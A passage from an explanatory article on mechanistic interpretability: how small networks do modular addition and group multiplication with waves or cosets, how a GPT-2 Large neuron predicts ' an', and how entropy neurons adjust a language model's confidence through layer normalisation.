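Neither neuron identifies the sum alone, since each gives different activations for pairs that add up to 5. Together they do better, because the unwanted waves have opposite signs in the two neurons and cancel. What remains is $2 + 2\cos(w(a+b))$. A cosine can't distinguish 5 from 7 on a clock face, so the network also needs neurons with other phases, which supply $\sin(w(a+b))$ and cancel the constant. The output weights then combine the two waves into a logit for each candidate answer $c$:

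$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Most of the trained networks use ReLU and not squaring. ReLU($x$) equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and we can rewrite the neuron's total as a product:

$$\cos wa + \cos wb = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Taking the absolute value of a wave doubles its frequency, so $|\cos(w(a+b)/2)|$ is mostly a constant plus a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$. A ReLU neuron therefore also contains the wave in $a+b$, but multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ and with weaker waves at multiples of its frequency.

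### Five frequencies and 512 neurons

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of arithmetic in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The paper studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. This network trained on 30% of the pairs and learned to answer the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

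Only six of the 56 frequencies are strong in the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector. Later parts of the network use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. Adding the waves for all five frequencies gives one clear peak, at the right answer.

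Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations with sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$ and products of these, all at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the fit explains more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons match the frequency of their activations. The 44 neurons with frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through a sine and a cosine of that frequency. The explanation therefore covers both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the logits. Because the network has no layer normalisation and only the unembedding comes after the neurons, logit attribution captures each neuron's full effect on the logits.

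The attention heads do some of the multiplying. Two heads multiply waves of one frequency before the neurons receive them, and the other two mostly strengthen the embedding's waves.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations and recorded the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the neurons' activations | Loss |
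|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the parts that are waves in $a+b$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

These results are unusually strong because the network performs slightly better when it is restricted to what the explanation describes, and fails completely when the parts the explanation covers are removed. In a separate test on the logits, removing any of the five frequencies clearly hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

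79 neurons miss the threshold for the fit, and Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged when they replaced the other 433. Keeping only ten directions shows that the network doesn't need whatever the 79 neurons add outside those directions, but they may still contribute within them. The fit also leaves up to 15% of the variance in each of the 433 unexplained. Some of this is probably a by-product of producing waves with ReLUs, as in the derivation above.

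### One formula with different numbers in it

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, write down a general formula for what they call a simple neuron. Up to scale, its weights are

$$\text{from } a:\ \cos(w(a - s_A)) \qquad \text{from } b:\ \cos(w(b - s_B)) \qquad \text{to } c:\ \alpha\cos(w(c - s_A - s_B))$$

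where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are shifts and $\alpha$ is a strength. To describe another neuron, we change the frequency, the two shifts and the strength. This is reuse of an explanation in the strict sense, and it goes further than it did with the curve detectors, because the same few numbers also predict the neuron's output weights. The formula fits best in wide networks. Many neurons in narrower ones have a weaker second frequency, and a few in very wide ones have a frequency halfway between two whole numbers, which earlier theories did not allow.

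The phase shifts follow a pattern across the layer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network in which each of the 512 neurons has a single frequency. Together the neurons cover all 11 available frequencies, and the phases within each frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. This even spread makes the unwanted waves cancel, as in the pair of clock-face neurons. The cancellation depends on how the phases of different neurons relate, so even a complete description of one neuron leaves it out.

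*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) uses a theory of how small networks train to predict the same grouping, in which neurons share frequencies but not phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in a generalised version of the task. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself can fail to settle on one frequency, even if it is active at the start.

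The formula also holds for networks trained from other seeds, but with different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In all four, a single wave in $a+b$ explained at least 92% of the variance along each direction that the output weights use. A researcher studying a new network of this kind can expect neurons that fit the formula, but has to run a Fourier transform to find their frequencies.

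The fit is looser in some other set-ups. In two-layer transformers, the average for these directions ranged from 72 to 95%. In networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it was 65 to 71%, and the embedding was no longer limited to a few frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reuses the Fourier measurements and frequency removals on networks trained with alternative learning rules, and again finds that they rely on a small set of input frequencies.

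### Clock and Pizza

In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that two networks may add in different ways even if their neurons have the same waves. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock, because it places $a$ and $b$ on a circle and adds their angles. The alternative, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 12 and 5 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 5. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which "slice" of the circle contains the midpoint.

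For one frequency, the two algorithms produce these logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the same one that ReLU neurons produce in the derivation above. It makes the Pizza weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart.

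Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, so that the second could not use attention to multiply. They cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time and compared the second network's logits with each formula. The Pizza explained about 99% of the variance on each of three circles, and the Clock about 75%. The Clock is the wrong algorithm for this network, yet 75% is within the range that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit. A further test exposed the error. The correct answer's logit should depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network, and it did depend on that distance in the network with constant attention.

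The Pizza network uses several circles to compensate for its weakness on pairs of opposite numbers, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention the network could use and found a fairly sharp switch between the two algorithms. More attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. An explanation that holds for one network could therefore be wrong for another that differs only in width.

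Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Among the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12%. In some of the networks that failed the test, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The percentages depend on the mix of designs that Zhong and colleagues trained, but they show that the well-explained networks are a selected group.

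### Two algorithms or one

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They found that first-layer neurons fit the simple-neuron formula in both kinds of transformer and in plain MLPs, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports the same.

The original theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets. This requires a modulus with smaller factors, like 91 = 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but a wave can still have nearly the same value at a set of numbers. At frequency 14, the wave's value is above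 0.99 at 0, 8, 16, 97 and 105. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons at each frequency favour one approximate coset of answers, and the right answer is the number that all the frequencies favour.

This view also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. Suppose a network adds up $m$ waves with randomly chosen frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

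$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $p = 113$, an even chance ($\rho = 0.5$) and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.4. The required number grows only logarithmically with $p$, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

In MLPs with up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of simple waves, and accuracy generally stayed at 100%. In transformers, some neurons beyond the first layer already contain waves in $a+b$, so the simple formula doesn't fit them. McCracken and colleagues don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why a one-layer MLP without a trainable embedding learns every available frequency while adding an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a few.

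Their account unifies the Clock and the Pizza by leaving out how the network multiplies, which is where the two differ. Predicting which pairs will be difficult for a network still requires knowing which of the two it uses. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on the level of detail, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) builds this into its definition of an interpretation.

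One proposed test for whether two networks share an interpretation doesn't require working out what that interpretation is. It uses variants of each network, made by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. The test compares a network's internal activations with those of its own variants and those of the other network. If neither is consistently closer, the networks count as equivalent.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this by hand and made 100 transformers for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, four algorithms based on sorting scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with two based on counting. The test also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on a sentence-completion task where earlier studies had found different circuits. Scores were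 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, researchers can make the variants only if they already know which parts of the network don't matter for the task. The test compares whole sets of activations, so a positive result doesn't match individual neurons across the two networks.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where every combination can be undone. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order of the rearrangements matters, so ordinary waves don't fit this group.

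Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, replaced the waves with representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute

$$\text{logit}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$. The formula then becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the account by Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

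Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in a 128-neuron network trained on $S_5$. The "sign" representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard one, and two were always off. The standard representation explained 88% of the variance of its neurons, but the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$, which the algorithm uses, accounted for only 11%. Removing the product's contribution raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, while removing the unexplained 12% did not affect performance.

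They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with both MLPs and transformers, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm but not the same representations. Even the number of representations varied between seeds. They saw this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Their conclusion fits the varying frequencies in modular addition.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the $S_5$ set-up exactly but concluded that the neurons test whether the combined rearrangement is in a coset, rather than multiply matrices. One such coset is the set of rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. In their account, the left and right rearrangements each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's total, depending on the coset each is in. The contributions add up to 0 if and only if the result is in the target coset.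 For example, 2 and −2 add up to 0, so the result is in the coset. With 4 and −2 the total is 2, so the neuron activates, and the result is not in the coset. With −4 and 2 the total is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron wrongly gives the same output as for a member. A second neuron with the signs reversed activates in this case.

By Stander and colleagues' measure, more than 99.2% of neurons across 228 networks trained on $S_5$ and the larger group $S_6$ concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup. When they removed the neurons that didn't, 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks lost no accuracy. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the ambiguity about negative totals, and the loss fell. Of the coset and matrix accounts, only the coset account predicts this decrease.

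They found no sign of matrix multiplication outside the sign representation, where it is just multiplying 1s and −1s. They also argue that most of the earlier evidence fits an explanation based on cosets equally well. A function that is constant on cosets tends to concentrate on a few representations, so the Fourier transform looks much the same under either explanation. The number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share also correlates with the trace, so the logits look similar too.

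The coset account of single neurons is the better supported of the two, because it predicts both the separate values that each neuron takes and the effect of changing the nonlinear function. The dispute also weakens the common inference from a neuron's Fourier spectrum to its mechanism. When a neuron's activations concentrate on a few Fourier components, those components compactly describe its response, but more than one mechanism may produce that response. The two teams disagreed even though both had the complete set of inputs, a tiny network and a well-understood task.

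In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to unify the accounts. They describe a structure called the ρ-set circuit and check it with compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy. McCracken and colleagues instead treat exact cosets as a special case of approximate ones, so that one description would cover both modular addition and rearrangements. They conjecture that this description holds for all groups, but they rely on the results of Stander and colleagues for rearrangements and didn't test the many groups between these two cases.

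### Numbers in language models

Some of this spectral structure also appears in models not trained on modular arithmetic. Language models represent numbers partly with waves, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same Fourier spikes (a few unusually strong frequencies) in transformers and in linear recurrent networks. But the networks differ in how well a simple linear classifier can read a number's remainder from the representation. The paper proves that the spikes are necessary for reading remainders this way, but not sufficient. A spike measures the strength of a wave, but other variation along the same directions can obscure that wave. Two models can therefore have matching spectra even though the classifier can read remainders from only one of them. These results are about whole representations, so they don't establish that any single neuron follows the formula for simple neurons.

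Numbers suit Fourier analysis because we know in advance that they have an order and that remainders repeat. Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for because they knew the task. They acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. A Fourier analysis of a neuron requires a known symmetry, unlike other kinds of spectral analysis, such as those that use the singular values of a language model's unembedding matrix or the eigenvalues of a small recurrent network. If a neuron activates on legal documents, for example, there is no agreed way to arrange its inputs around a circle, so there is no set of waves to fit.

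## The GPT-2 neuron that predicts the word "an"

Most neurons in a language model have no known symmetry to exploit, but they all add to a residual stream, which the model compares with a fixed list of tokens at the end. If a neuron's output weights closely match one token, we can tell what the neuron promotes without knowing what activates it. Miller and Neo (2023) explained a neuron this way in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They found it at a 48-hour hackathon, in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

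The researchers wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the first sound of the next word, but GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so it must choose the article before writing that word.

### One pair of prompts

Miller and Neo struggled to find a prompt for which GPT-2's top prediction was " an" (the token includes the space before the word). They gave up on GPT-2 Small before finding one that worked for GPT-2 Large. The prompt's first sentence describes climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, which makes an article likely after the unfinished second sentence, "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the top prediction became " a".

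They applied the logit lens after each of the model's 36 layers, which researchers number from 0. Over roughly the first 30 layers, the residual stream moved towards " a", the more common article. After the MLP in layer 31, it jumped towards " an". To test whether that MLP caused the change, they patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run. With $D$ as the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", Miller and Neo scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

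$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 1 in the apple run and −1 in the lemon run. A patch that raises $D$ to 0 in the lemon run recovers 50% of the difference between the runs and makes "a" and "an" equally likely.

Patching the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Miller and Neo then patched its 5,120 neurons one at a time, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful to this choice. They weren't sure why the layer recovered only half when the logit lens had made it look decisive. They suggested that the MLP in layer 33 might promote " a" in the lemon run, whatever happens in layer 31.

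Neel Nanda, who led the first modular addition study and was a judge at the hackathon, found the patching the most convincing part of the original entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*. This causal test shows that neuron 892 carries information that distinguishes the apple prompt from the lemon prompt, and that this information is enough to close half of the gap when everything else stays as it was in the lemon run.

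But this result comes from a single pair of prompts, and Miller and Neo acknowledged that it only establishes the neuron's importance there. Like any patching test, this one misses whatever the two prompts share, such as the need for an article. It also doesn't show that the model depends on the neuron, because other neurons might produce " an" without it. Testing that requires ablating the neuron in the apple run. The hackathon entry did something similar, but it reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero. Nanda objected that this seemed more likely to break the model, because these neurons almost never have strongly negative activations.

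A reader also asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many small tasks and kept the one that worked. They replied that this was the first task they had investigated. But they had searched for a prompt where the model succeeded, so the prompt isn't typical of how GPT-2 handles "an".

### Ten million tokens of text

Neuroscope, an online catalogue, shows the 20 texts that most activate each GPT-2 neuron. In its texts for neuron 892, the next token after the strongest activations was also " an".

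To look beyond the top 20, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They grouped the token positions by the neuron's activation and recorded how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each group. The share rose somewhat unevenly with the activation until " an" was always the top prediction.

So a high activation is a reliable sign that the model is about to predict " an". But the test doesn't measure how many of the model's " an" predictions involve this neuron. The model made about 1,500 such predictions in the sample. If the neuron had been inactive for half of them, the plot would have looked much the same, because those 750 cases would have been a tiny fraction of the millions of positions with low activations.

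The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the sample, eight times as often as the model predicted it. Miller and Neo suggest that smaller models may default to " a" because it is more common. An explanation of how GPT-2 Large predicts " an" therefore covers a task the model usually fails.

### The congruence score

The output weights offer a reason for the correlation. Miller and Neo define the congruence of a neuron $n$ with a token $t$ as the dot product

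$$\text{congruence}(n,t) = w_{out}^{(n)} \cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so $u_t$ is also the token's embedding. Congruence is thus a single entry of the product $W_U w_{out}$ from logit attribution.

Neuron 892 is more congruent with " an" than with any other token. It is also far more congruent with " an" than any other neuron in the model, although a few others score fairly high and may contribute to the prediction. In effect, the neuron adds a copy of the " an" vector to the residual stream. The patching result alone didn't show this because, as Miller and Neo point out, the neuron could have produced the same recovery by suppressing " a" or by activating a later neuron that promotes " an".

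The neuron's other strong matches include "An" with and without a leading space, "an" without one, and " Ancients". These tokens have little meaning in common, so the neuron seems to promote a spelling rather than a part of speech. The tokens may simply have similar vectors, in which case a neuron that promotes one would also promote the others.

A commenter objected that the size of the output weights is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, its effect stays exactly the same, but its congruence falls to a tenth of what it was. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, for which this rescaling isn't exact, but congruence still leaves out how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron with congruence 2 and activation 5 adds 10 to a logit, while one with congruence 10 and activation 0.5 adds only 5.

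Like logit attribution, congruence captures only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and the four layers after layer 31 could cancel what the neuron adds or build on it. Miller and Neo asked whether congruence really measures how much a neuron predicts a token, and said they didn't know.

### Looking for equally clean neurons

Miller and Neo then used congruence to search for similar neurons, first looking for tokens whose best neuron scored well above the second best. They found neuron 1921 in layer 28, which matches " though". Its activation tracked predictions of " though" much less cleanly, because the neuron also promotes " however".

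Their second search required the match to be exclusive in both directions. The neuron had to be the best match for the token, and the token had to be the best match for the neuron. They scored each such pair by multiplying its lead over the next-best token by its lead over the next-best neuron. These invented congruences show how the method works:

| | " an" | " though" | " however" |
|---|---|---|---|
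| Neuron A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Neuron C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Neuron A and " an" are each other's best match. The pair leads neuron A's next-best token by 8 and the next-best neuron for " an" by 6, so it scores 8 × 6 = 48. Neuron B and " though" are also each other's best match, but " though" leads " however" by only 1, so that pair scores 1 × 6 = 6. The token " however" is excluded because its best neuron matches " though" more strongly.

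The highest-scoring pair in GPT-2 Large was neuron 4142 of layer 33 with the token "i". Miller and Neo plotted the top five pairs, and in all five the neuron's activation strongly tracked predictions of its token. One of the five tokens was "an" without a space, which pairs with a different neuron, number 4549 of layer 34. The explanation "this neuron adds token $t$'s vector to the stream" therefore applies to at least five other neurons if we change the token, though the evidence for these is a correlation and a weight match, with no patching test.

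Miller and Neo didn't test pairs further down the ranking, so we don't know how many would work or how well the score separates good pairs from bad ones. The search also penalises neurons that promote several related tokens, which may be just as easy to explain. It can't find predictions that depend on many moderately congruent neurons or on attention heads. A group of odd tokens had very high congruence with neuron 3354 of layer 35 and also ranked near the top for many other neurons, so a high score doesn't always mean that a neuron is about that token.

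### The same neuron in other models

Nanda wanted to see the result replicated in other models and expected this to be fairly easy. Nobody seems to have published a counterpart of neuron 892 in another model. There is more evidence that neurons of the same general type recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found families of neurons that promote or suppress sets of tokens in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

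Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, turned congruence into a general search for what they call next-token neurons. They scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token and took the top scorers in the last few layers, dropping the requirement that no other neuron match the token. They applied the search to three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, and their examples include neurons for "then" and "time" in GPT-2 Small and for "about" in Pythia-160M. They weren't looking for an " an" neuron in each model, so their results show only that the method and the general account of what such neurons do to the output can be reused.

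The dot product of an attention head's output with a neuron's input weights measures how much the head contributes to the neuron's activation. By this measure, one head in GPT-2 Large activated a "number" neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", while another activated it in phrases such as "mobile number". A label based on the neuron's output weights can't distinguish these cases, because the neuron's output is the same in both.

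This part of the analysis has weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, then used it to classify new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, while guessing would score about 0.5. Ablating a head reduced the probability of the token more on prompts where the head was active, but the reductions were small.

### How the model knows that a vowel is coming

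Neuron 892 promotes " an" when it activates, but its output weights don't explain why it activates before "apple" and not before "lemon". When a reader asked about this, Miller and Neo said they had briefly checked how well the residual stream matched the neuron's input weights after each layer. The match didn't begin to build until layer 16, and no single layer seemed responsible, which was part of why they didn't pursue the question.

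The match then increased sharply after the MLP in layer 31. This increase can't have caused the neuron to activate, because the neuron is in that MLP, and Miller and Neo attribute it almost entirely to the neuron's own output. The neuron's input weights also resemble the " an" vector, though less closely than its output weights do, so it responds to something similar to what it adds to the stream. Miller and Neo concluded that the neuron is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. If so, earlier layers have already moved the prediction towards " an", and the neuron moves it further.

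More recent work on other models gives a better idea of what those earlier layers might do. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by training a simple classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. They trained it on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got 129 of 132 exceptions right across the three models. A single direction in the word vectors therefore records the sound and not just the first letter.

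Kim and Lee then fitted a linear map from the model's state just before the article to its state one token later, just before the following word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time. They used the same map to carry the vowel direction back to the earlier position, and changed the state along that direction to a value typical of the other article. At the best layers, this flipped the model's choice of article in 84 to 90% of cases. So the models appear to forecast the word after the article and choose the article to match that word's first sound. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the following word, which are probably the easiest cases to forecast. They also say they haven't identified the exact computations.

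In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders to trace some of the intermediate steps in the Qwen-3 models. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that replace the neurons of an MLP layer with a larger set of units (features), only a few of which are active at once. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant", which in turn activated others that promote "a" or "an". When they switched off the features for the planned word, the model did worse on examples that required "an" but hardly changed on those that required "a". Such interventions had much less effect when all the other features were frozen, so the features for the planned word act largely through intermediate features. The features that promote "an" have a role similar to neuron 892's, but they are not single neurons.

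GPT-2 Large may do this differently. The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a" and seldom had any features for a planned word active, and GPT-2 Large is between them in size. Its task with the fruit trees was also easier, because it could retrieve "apple" from the prompt. Miller and Neo's patching suggests that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the final position. The match with neuron 892's input weights begins to increase ten layers earlier, so the early increase may reflect something else, such as the need for an article. Nobody seems to have traced what happens between the arrival of "apple" in layer 26 and the neuron's activation in layer 31.

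## Neurons that adjust a language model's confidence

Neuron 892 was easy to label because its output weights resemble one token's vector. Many neurons have no such match. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case while comparing GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. In one GPT-2 Medium model, L23.945 (neuron 945 of layer 23, the last layer) has the 15th largest weight norm, which measures the overall size of a neuron's weights. Yet its effect on the logits, $W_U w_{out}$, varies less from token to token than any other neuron's in the model.

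A neuron that adds about the same amount to every logit barely changes the probabilities. L23.945 is in the last layer, so no later layer can use its output either. A researcher relying on logit attribution alone would have called this neuron unimportant.

The neuron's large weights suggested that it did something. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should have shrunk them if the neuron had no effect. Katz and Belinkov had already noticed similar neurons and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron acted through layer normalisation, the only step between the last layer and the unembedding matrix.

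### How a longer vector lowers confidence

For a recentred residual stream $x$, the spread that layer normalisation divides by is proportional to the length $|x|$. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, we get

$$\text{logits} \propto \frac{W_U\,x}{|x|}$$

Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ at right angles to $x$, and the unembedding matrix turns $n$ into almost nothing. The numerator stays the same but the stream gets longer, which multiplies every logit by

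$$\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{|x|^2 + |n|^2}}$$

If $n$ is about 1.7 times as long as $x$ (exactly $\sqrt 3$ times), this factor is one half. For three tokens, halving the logits has this effect:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 nats |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 nats |

Entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1.10 nats if three tokens are equally likely. A neuron can raise entropy without changing how the tokens rank, which lowers the probability of the top one. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that makes its text more random, has the same effect.

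The formula may also explain why the neuron's weights are so large, since adding a vector half as long as the stream, at a right angle to it, lengthens the stream by only 12%.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed L23.945's activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher values of L23.945, the normalisation denominator and the entropy increased dramatically, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called L23.945 an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, L22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the reverse direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the denominator and lowered the entropy. They found an even more extreme pair in a GPT-2 Small model.

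A neuron can shorten the stream only if the stream already extends in the direction that the neuron reduces. Let $c$ be the stream's component along the entropy neuron's direction and $r$ the length of everything else. A neuron that adds an amount $m$ along this direction changes the length to

$$\sqrt{r^2 + (c + m)^2}$$

If $r = 3$ and $c = 4$, the length is 5. An anti-entropy neuron that adds −4 shortens it to 3.

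Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, and they concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. A negative $c$ could explain these cases, because adding a positive amount would then shorten the stream at first. But nobody seems to have checked whether this is what happened, and the neuron's small direct effect on the logits could also be responsible. Gurnee and colleagues also warned that forcing an activation to a fixed value doesn't show that the model normally uses the neuron to regulate its uncertainty.

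### Directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores

Stolfo and colleagues looked for the part of the residual stream that entropy neurons write to. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. With so many more outputs than inputs, it is surprising that a vector with a large norm can have almost no effect on the logits.

The singular value decomposition of this matrix has 768 input directions $v_i$, sorted here from the most stretched to the least. The singular values fall sharply to almost zero around index 755, so about a dozen directions have hardly any influence on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these an effective null space. (A true null space contains the directions that a matrix turns into exactly zero.) They measured how much of a neuron's output lies in the last 12 directions with

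$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{last 12}} (v_i \cdot w_{out})^2}}{|w_{out}|}$$

A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. If a neuron's output weights have length 10 and the part in these directions has length 9.8, $\rho$ is 0.98. The part outside them still has length of about 2, so even a neuron with a very high $\rho$ can have some direct effect on the logits.

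Six entropy neurons in the last layer were selected for their large norms and the low variance of their effects on the logits. All six write almost exclusively to the near-null directions, which is partly expected given how they were selected. The sharp drop in the matrix's singular values is more surprising, because it doesn't depend on the choice of neurons.

Dropout may partly explain the drop. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly set parts of the residual stream to zero. The version trained with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, but they didn't test this on the neurons themselves.

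Next, they measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through layer normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss, over 25,600 tokens of web text. This is the total effect, TE. They then repeated the ablation but held the denominator at its value from the normal run, which leaves only the direct effect, DE. The share that depends on the normalisation is

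$$1 - \frac{DE}{TE}$$

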